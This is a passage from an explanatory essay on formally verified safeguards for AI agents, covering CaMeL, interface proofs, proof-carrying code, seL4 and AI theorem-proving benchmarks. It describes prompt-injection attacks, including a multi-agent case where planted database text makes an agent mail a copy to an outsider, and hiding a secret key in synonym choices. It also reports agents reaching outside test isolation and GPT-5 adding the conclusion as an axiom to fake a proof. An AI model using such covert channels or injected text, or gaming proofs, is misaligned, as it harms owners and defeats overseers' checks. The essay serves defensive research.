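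CaMeL also lacks a theorem like Moon and Varshney's, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in its interpreter, including one of a kind known since the 1970s. In that leak, a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is below some amount. CaMeL labels the variable secret if it changes. If it doesn't, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals something about the balance.

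Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, a small programming language for agents with an interpreter verified in the proof assistant Lean. They prove that secret inputs can't influence public outputs, though an observer may still learn something from whether the program finishes. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the owner had asked the agent to make whatever payment a certain file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had marked the file's contents as trusted because it couldn't do the task otherwise. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of any defence that tracks where data came from, since the fraud can be detected only from the meaning of the text.

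### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Fixing the program first makes many tasks harder, because the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 multi-step professional tasks with no data policies enabled. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the paper, also worked on CaMeL.

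Data policies reduce task success further. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts at each of 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 attempts without policies and in 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it succeeded in 34 without policies and in 18 with them. Their own agent succeeded in 36 of 48 with GPT-5.2, partly because it can choose to trust some data. When they removed that option, its score with a third model fell from 36 to 30.

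Two other tests had similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *CapLite* (2026) used small models and found that 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Both papers propose rival defences, so they may not have tested CaMeL at its best.

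CaMeL's security benefit is harder to measure than its drawbacks. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, had some success against every frontier model in a large trial. A guarantee is most valuable against attacks that no benchmark contains yet, so a benchmark can't measure that value.

Because the plan is a program, it can also be checked before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate it into a finite-state machine and test it against rules such as "a host must not be isolated without approval". If the check fails, the privileged model gets the counterexample and can repair the plan before any tool runs. The translation over-approximates the plan by allowing loops to run any number of times, so the check may reject a safe plan.

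### Whether every effect passes through the interface

Moon and Varshney's theorem is about boundary events, so it guarantees something about the outside world only if every effect the agent can have appears as one of those events. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. The proof can't establish it, just as a proof about a pendulum's equations can't establish that a real pendulum obeys them.

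The assumption fails if the agent can reach the network directly from code it runs, or if it can exploit a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend placing the verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox, which engineers test and audit but don't prove correct. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached other organizations' systems, though these boundaries were not formally verified. Those incidents don't contradict the theorem, but they are a reason not to assume that a boundary is complete just because its designers intended it to be.

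An effect can also bypass the rules through an ordinary feature. Many calendar services email an invitation to every guest at a meeting. If the policy treats a new meeting as only a calendar entry, the agent can send text to any address without breaking the email rule. Loading a web page is also an effect, because it sends a request to the site. To find all such effects, someone has to know in detail what each tool does, including tools that other companies run and can change at any time.

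The agent's reply to its owner is another effect. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL doesn't inspect this text. If a document contains the line "forward this file to the finance office" with an attacker's address, the agent may repeat the line in its summary. The owner may then forward the file, and no interface around the agent can stop that.

Connecting several agents can create a vulnerability even if each one is secure alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained text with instructions to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled this text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treats every request as a trusted instruction, and the third agent sent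 the copy.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan. They solve this by passing data between agents through a separate channel that the privileged models can't read. In a larger test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel.

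The agents in that experiment had no rules about recipients. A list of approved addresses at the email tool would have stopped the copy. An advantage of placing the rule at this boundary is that it applies no matter which agent makes the request or how the request came about.

### What a permitted message can contain

Suppose the email tool works exactly as proved, every effect passes through it, and the owner's accountant is an approved recipient. The agent writes to the accountant, "The attached invoice is genuine. Please pay it today." If the invoice is forged, the message is false and may cost the owner a lot of money. The policy still holds, because the event is $\text{Sent}(r,m)$ with an approved $r$.

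The agent could also pressure the accountant, for example by claiming that the owner is ill and mustn't be disturbed. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason. A rule can refer to the message $m$, for example to limit its length or forbid attachments. But whether the invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the software, so a rule about that would need a world model after all.

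A message can also carry a secret without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent knows a 128-bit encryption key. An email with 128 places where either of two synonyms would fit can encode the whole key and still read normally. Anyone who later sees the email and knows the code can recover the key, so the accountant doesn't need to be an accomplice.

A narrower interface slows the leak. Garby and colleagues note that a choice among $n$ permitted values reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits. If the agent can only pick one of 20 fixed replies and one of 10 approved recipients, it has 200 options and can convey about 7.6 bits per message. Leaking the key would take at least 17 messages, which is more than two weeks at a limit of one message a day.

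Limits on how much data an agent can upload protect large secrets better than small ones. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes verified networks that guarantee such a limit. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, a limit of one gigabyte a day would delay their theft by almost three years. The same limit would not protect the encryption key, which is only 16 bytes long.

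### Narrow and broad interfaces

An agent limited to 20 fixed replies can confirm a delivery date, but it can't explain why the parcel is late. It needs free text to do that, and the proof then guarantees little about what the agent tells people. The table shows this tradeoff for several interfaces.

| Interface | What a proof can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fixed replies to 10 approved recipients | Any other text or recipient | The wrong reply at a bad moment |
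| Free text to 10 approved recipients | Any other recipient | Lies, pressure, hidden secrets |
| A browser limited to listed sites | Requests to other sites | Whatever the agent can enter into those sites' forms |
| A shell, which runs typed commands | Little, unless the rules restrict the commands | Whatever the permitted programs can do |
| A motor torque between −1 and 1 | A stronger torque | A fallen pendulum |

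Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with a general shell, the guarantee covers only what can be guaranteed about the shell. An interface whose only action is "run this command" is still broad, because the action's argument can be any program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will follow a given nontrivial rule about its behavior. The rule can instead allow only a few known commands, but this turns the shell back into a narrow interface.

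For many broad interfaces, nobody has written down what a proof should establish. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the security requirements for agents that use the web, file systems or mobile apps remain underspecified. Broad interfaces also make it harder to fix a plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to allow in advance for every path navigation might take, and it produced about three times as much text as all the screen-reading calls combined.

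Companies will want broad interfaces because those make agents useful. Gekker and colleagues warn that verified systems mustn't be so restrictive that they prevent productive work. A reasonable compromise is to give an agent different interfaces for different tasks. An agent that pays invoices needs exact fields for the amount and the account, but no shell. An agent that writes software needs a shell, but it can work on a copy of the code on a machine with no network connection, and a person can review the result before anyone uses it. The compromise is weakest for agents whose job is to talk to people, because they need to write free text.

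The last row of the table shows that a narrow interface isn't enough. A few lines of code can provably keep the pendulum controller's torque between −1 and 1, but the rod can still fall. If it starts at rest one radian from upright and the torque stays at zero, it is horizontal after about 0.8 seconds. If an arbitrary oracle replaced the network, no one could prove that the rod stays up, because the oracle might always output zero. Refusing an action doesn't help either, since that also leaves the torque at zero.

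The guarantee depends less on how many actions the interface allows than on whether the software can detect the harm from the action and its own records. A payment over the daily limit breaks the rule whatever happens next. But the effect of a torque depends on the pendulum's angle and speed, and the effect of an email depends on its reader. Engineers can turn the pendulum's interface into a shield by adding a sensor and the equations of motion, but no such equations exist for predicting how an accountant will respond to the forged invoice.

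## Verifying what an AI produces, and the specifications it must meet

The text of a computer program and a definition of its language can settle whether the program sorts every list correctly, whereas no check inside an email tool can establish that an attached invoice is genuine. This suggests another way to get a guarantee, in which the AI doesn't act but delivers a product, such as a program, a chip design or a plan, with a proof that the product meets its specification. A small trusted checker verifies the proof, and people use the product only if the proof is valid, so the AI itself can stay unverified.

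### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University introduced this arrangement in 1996 for code from untrusted programmers, and called it proof-carrying code. One of their examples was the packet filter, a small program that runs inside the core of an operating system and determines which application gets each piece of incoming network data. A faulty filter could overwrite the system's memory, so the filter's author had to attach a proof that it reads and writes only where allowed. The operating system computed from the machine code what needed proving, checked the proof, and then ran the filter without further checks.

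Writing a proof is harder than checking it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal replaces the author with an AI and extends the idea to hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarize it, engineers start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory devices and processors, each proven to meet its specification. They then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. The proposal covers hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. On some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in neighboring rows.

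Dickson's question about the DNA synthesizer also applies to hardware. A buyer can check the exact program file they will run, but a proof about a chip covers only its design, not the chip the factory made.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now follows the same division of labour. Ammann writes that today's proof tools were designed for people, and wants to replace them with a shared store in which many AI agents can work in parallel. The store would hold programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and could reject any entry that lacks a valid proof. In September 2026, the programme began taking proposals from teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system.

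### Finding a proof and checking it

A short program that reverses the digits of a whole number shows how the two jobs differ. It moves the digits one at a time from a variable called cur to another called res. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), and finally (0, 321). The specification requires the result to be the reversed number, or zero if that number is too large to store.

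Proving this for every input requires a loop invariant, which plays the same role for a loop as a barrier function does for a plant. Here the invariant is that moving the remaining digits of cur onto the end of res gives the right answer, so when cur reaches zero, res is the answer.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of proof in about two minutes. Finding the invariant takes some insight, but Lean's kernel checks the finished proof mechanically.

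CORA has to verify whatever network it is given, whereas an AI that writes a program can choose one with a short proof. If it can't prove its first version correct, it can write a simpler one, losing only time. The developers who retrained the navigation controller also had some of this freedom, but much less than a programmer has.

A provable program may be worse in other ways, though. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system in which language models write programs in Dafny. On 100 easy competition problems, it produced 75 verified programs, but only 32 of them passed the competition's own tests. Of the rest, 39 took too long and four used too much memory, neither of which the proofs covered. None failed by giving a wrong answer. Part of the slowness may come from converting the programs to Python for the tests.

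The original difficulty remains when the AI's product is itself a neural network. If an AI designs a network to balance the pendulum, someone still has to prove that the closed loop is safe. For the pendulum, the AI could deliver a short formula instead, but nobody knows a short formula that recognises pedestrians in camera images.

The difficulty also returns when the AI's product acts on a world people can't model well. Dalrymple and colleagues give medical diagnosis as a possible application, which would need a world model of human physiology and disease.

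### seL4 and HACMS

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates the other programs on a computer from one another. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its main proof in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof, including libraries, has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, or roughly two lines of C per person per working day. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

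They proved that the C code behaves exactly as an abstract specification requires, which also means it never crashes or overruns its memory. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the assumption about the compiler. They had also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, it ignores interrupts during most operations, so the proof doesn't have to cover an interruption at every possible moment.

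HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software against attackers. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In one exercise, the attackers started with control of the camera software and couldn't reach the flight controls. Only the critical components had proofs, so the result shows the value of isolating the rest. It also shows that proofs can be useful in practice even when their assumptions about hardware are unproved.

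Proofs on this scale have been rare because they take so much work, and Ammann notes that the work has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

### What AI could prove by October 2026

AI has already made proofs about small programs take much less work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported success rates from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny for code written to a given specification. In DafnyBench, an older benchmark, a model only has to fill in missing hints for the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's success rate on DafnyBench rose from about 68% to about 89%. A higher figure of 96% combines the successes of all the models tested.

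*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) is a harder benchmark of 1,006 programming-competition problems in the language Rust, each with a specification, a program and a proof. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from an English description for 97.5% of problems, but when given the code and specification, it proved that the code met the specification for only 13.8%.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for every problem in a slightly earlier edition of the benchmark, 1,325 theorems in all. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours for $1,792. Different test conditions explain part of the difference in results. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, while Opus could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus the benchmark's original task, with ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest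 proofs. It solved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier, but this conflict of interest matters less than usual because anyone can recheck a Lean proof. The translation into Lean is less well checked. They restated every specification in their own format and could validate only 658 of the 1,007 with the benchmark's tests. For another 178, they describe reviewing a sample of 40 and finding no errors, but the translation is still part of the trusted base.

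In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested a system from Amazon Web Services that runs on Anthropic's Fable 5. On NTP4VC, a set of proof tasks from existing verification projects, the system settled 597 of 600 tasks, nine of them by proving the statement false. The best result in the study that introduced the benchmark was 3%.

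Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test, AEGIS, from Rust programs that AI had written. The proofs must handle details such as numbers that overflow and lists that change inside loops. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements. The rate was 66.7% for statements about easy problems and 37.6% for those about hard ones. Some of the statements it did not prove may be false, so it may have proved a larger share of the true ones.

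| Benchmark and date of result | What the AI had to supply | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Code and proof | 27% in Lean, 82% in Dafny |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Proof, in one attempt | 13.8% |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% |
| CLEVER, May 2026 | Specification, code and proof | up to 59 of 161 |
| VERINA, October 2026 | Proof or refutation | 189 of 189 |
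| NTP4VC, October 2026 | Proof or refutation | 597 of 600 |
| AEGIS, October 2026 | Proof, within 30 minutes | 1,054 of 2,000 |
| VeriContest, October 2026 | Proof, with repeated checks | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems |

These programs are small. The longest in VeriContest has 334 lines, about 4% as many as seL4. A kernel's parts also depend on one another, unlike separate puzzles. The results therefore don't show that an AI could verify a new kernel in a week. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of their result carries over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

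### Eight grades of specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof checker handles only verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The examples below place a pendulum, a sorting routine and the instruction "do no harm" on their scale.

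| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An agent with a task but no safety requirement |
| 1 | The judgement of a pool of people | Judges decide whether an agent's letters do harm |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Do no harm", as a language model interprets it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The pendulum's permitted angles, or the correct output of a sorting routine |
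| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | "Send no harmful letter", where a trained network labels letters as harmful |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | "Harm" built from audited definitions of injury, debt and so on |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of harm in logic |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | No known example |

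The pendulum and the sorting routine are both at Level 3, where engineers regularly write specifications. "Do no harm" can be at any of several levels, depending on who or what decides what counts as harm. At Levels 1 and 2 there is no formal statement to prove. At Level 4 there is one, but the proof relies on the labels a network gives the letters, including the wrong ones.

A specification could avoid defining harm by forbidding advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. A specification could also use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but they warn that substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them. For example, an agent that has to keep complaints low might make it difficult to complain.

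### Proved and still wrong

Even a Level 3 specification can leave something out. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output $y_1,\dots,y_m$ be in ascending order:

$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_m.$$

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program can return a list of zeros. The specification also has to require that each value appear in the output exactly as often as in the input.

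Experts make this kind of mistake too. In one VeriContest problem, a program has to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and return −1 for both if the number isn't there. Xie and colleagues found that their specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the meaningless answer −9 and −8. They caught this by running the specification on deliberately wrong outputs, a method that exposed 60 incomplete specifications in problems human experts had already reviewed.

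### Whether language models translate faithfully

A specification usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language, which someone has to translate into logic without changing its meaning. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut tested in April 2026 whether language models distort these translations to make proofs easier (*Do LLMs Game Formalization?*).

In one experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received 303 logic problems in English, each with some premises and a conclusion. The model had to translate the premises into axioms, which the proof assistant Lean accepts without proof, and the conclusion into a theorem. It then tried to prove or disprove the theorem, and could answer that the conclusion was uncertain. In some runs, the instructions specified which answer to prove, or included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In others, the model translated the problem first and then had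 to write the proof without changing the translation.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models did everything in one pass. When the models were free to choose their answer, their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. They mostly reported failure when told to prove something that didn't follow. Kim and colleagues examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 came from faithful translations.

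Separating translation from proof made things worse. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of about 900 runs, and most often the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula. Its answer was correct, but the proof was trivial because it didn't have to show that the last summer Olympics were the ones in Tokyo.

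A strict checker can stop the first kind of error. Ganguly and colleagues fix the theorem in advance and reject any proof that uses axioms outside an approved list, which would have blocked GPT-5's additions. The mistranslated premise would still get through, because it was part of the approved problem.

The evidence has limits. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. Kim and colleagues used another language model to judge faithfulness, and it missed some clear errors, such as the translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Distorted translations that led to correct answers may also have gone unnoticed. In the two-step runs, a model that discovered a bad translation could not go back and fix it, which may have encouraged it to add axioms.

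### When the AI also writes the specification

Suppose a business owner asks an AI for a program that pays "this month's invoices", meaning invoices due this month, but the AI takes this to mean invoices dated this month. If the AI writes both the specification and the program from its own reading, the proof that the program meets the specification succeeds, because both contain the same misreading. In October, the program still doesn't pay an invoice dated 28 September and due on 12 October.

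Having two systems write specifications separately from the same request can catch this. A prover then tries to show that the two specifications are equivalent. If one uses the invoice date and the other the due date, the proof fails, and the September invoice is a case where they differ. The owner can then say what should happen to that invoice without reading any logic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find such cases, and Ammann's programme plans tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

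*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with specifications written by people. AI agents wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and then tried to prove them equivalent to the human ones. In the first run with Claude Opus 4.6, 59 pairs turned out to be equivalent. For 66 others, the agent blamed the human specification, and for 22 it judged that both readings were defensible. The whole audit found 80 human specifications that were arguably wrong, compared with 18 flagged by an earlier method based on automatic tests. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding from the audit.

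So having a person write the specification isn't a safe fallback on its own. But agreement between two drafts is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that one is wrong. Two models trained on similar text may misread a request in the same way, and two specifications that no program could satisfy also count as equivalent. A good audit would also test the specification on correct and incorrect outputs, as Xie and colleagues did, and have people decide the cases where the drafts differ.

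Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is translating old C code to Rust, where the new program has to behave like the old one. Nobody has to describe the intended behaviour from scratch, but the new program may reproduce the old one's mistakes.

### Which tasks can end in a checkable product

Verifying what an AI produces works best when the work is finished before anyone uses it and the specification covers what people care about. Cryptographic software, compilers and processor designs are good candidates, and Ammann lists all three. A power grid schedule can also come with a proof, but the proof applies only to a model of demand and equipment.

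A negotiation has no finished product to check in advance, because each offer depends on the other side's reply. A checker could confirm that a draft contract stays below an agreed price, but not that the negotiator told the truth. Advice is a finished text, but its value depends on the person who follows it. A proof can confirm the arithmetic in a pension plan without establishing that the plan suits someone about to lose their job.

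Running a laboratory falls in between. An AI can write out an experiment in advance, and a checker can confirm that, according to a model of the heater, no flask gets hotter than 60 degrees. If the AI instead adjusts the experiment as results come in, it is again a policy in a closed loop, controlling chemical reactions instead of a pendulum. Checking each adjustment would require completing a proof before the next one is due, and a model that covers unexpected reactions. The AI could still write a verified shield that switches off the heater at 60 degrees, though this is safe only if the reaction doesn't produce heat itself.
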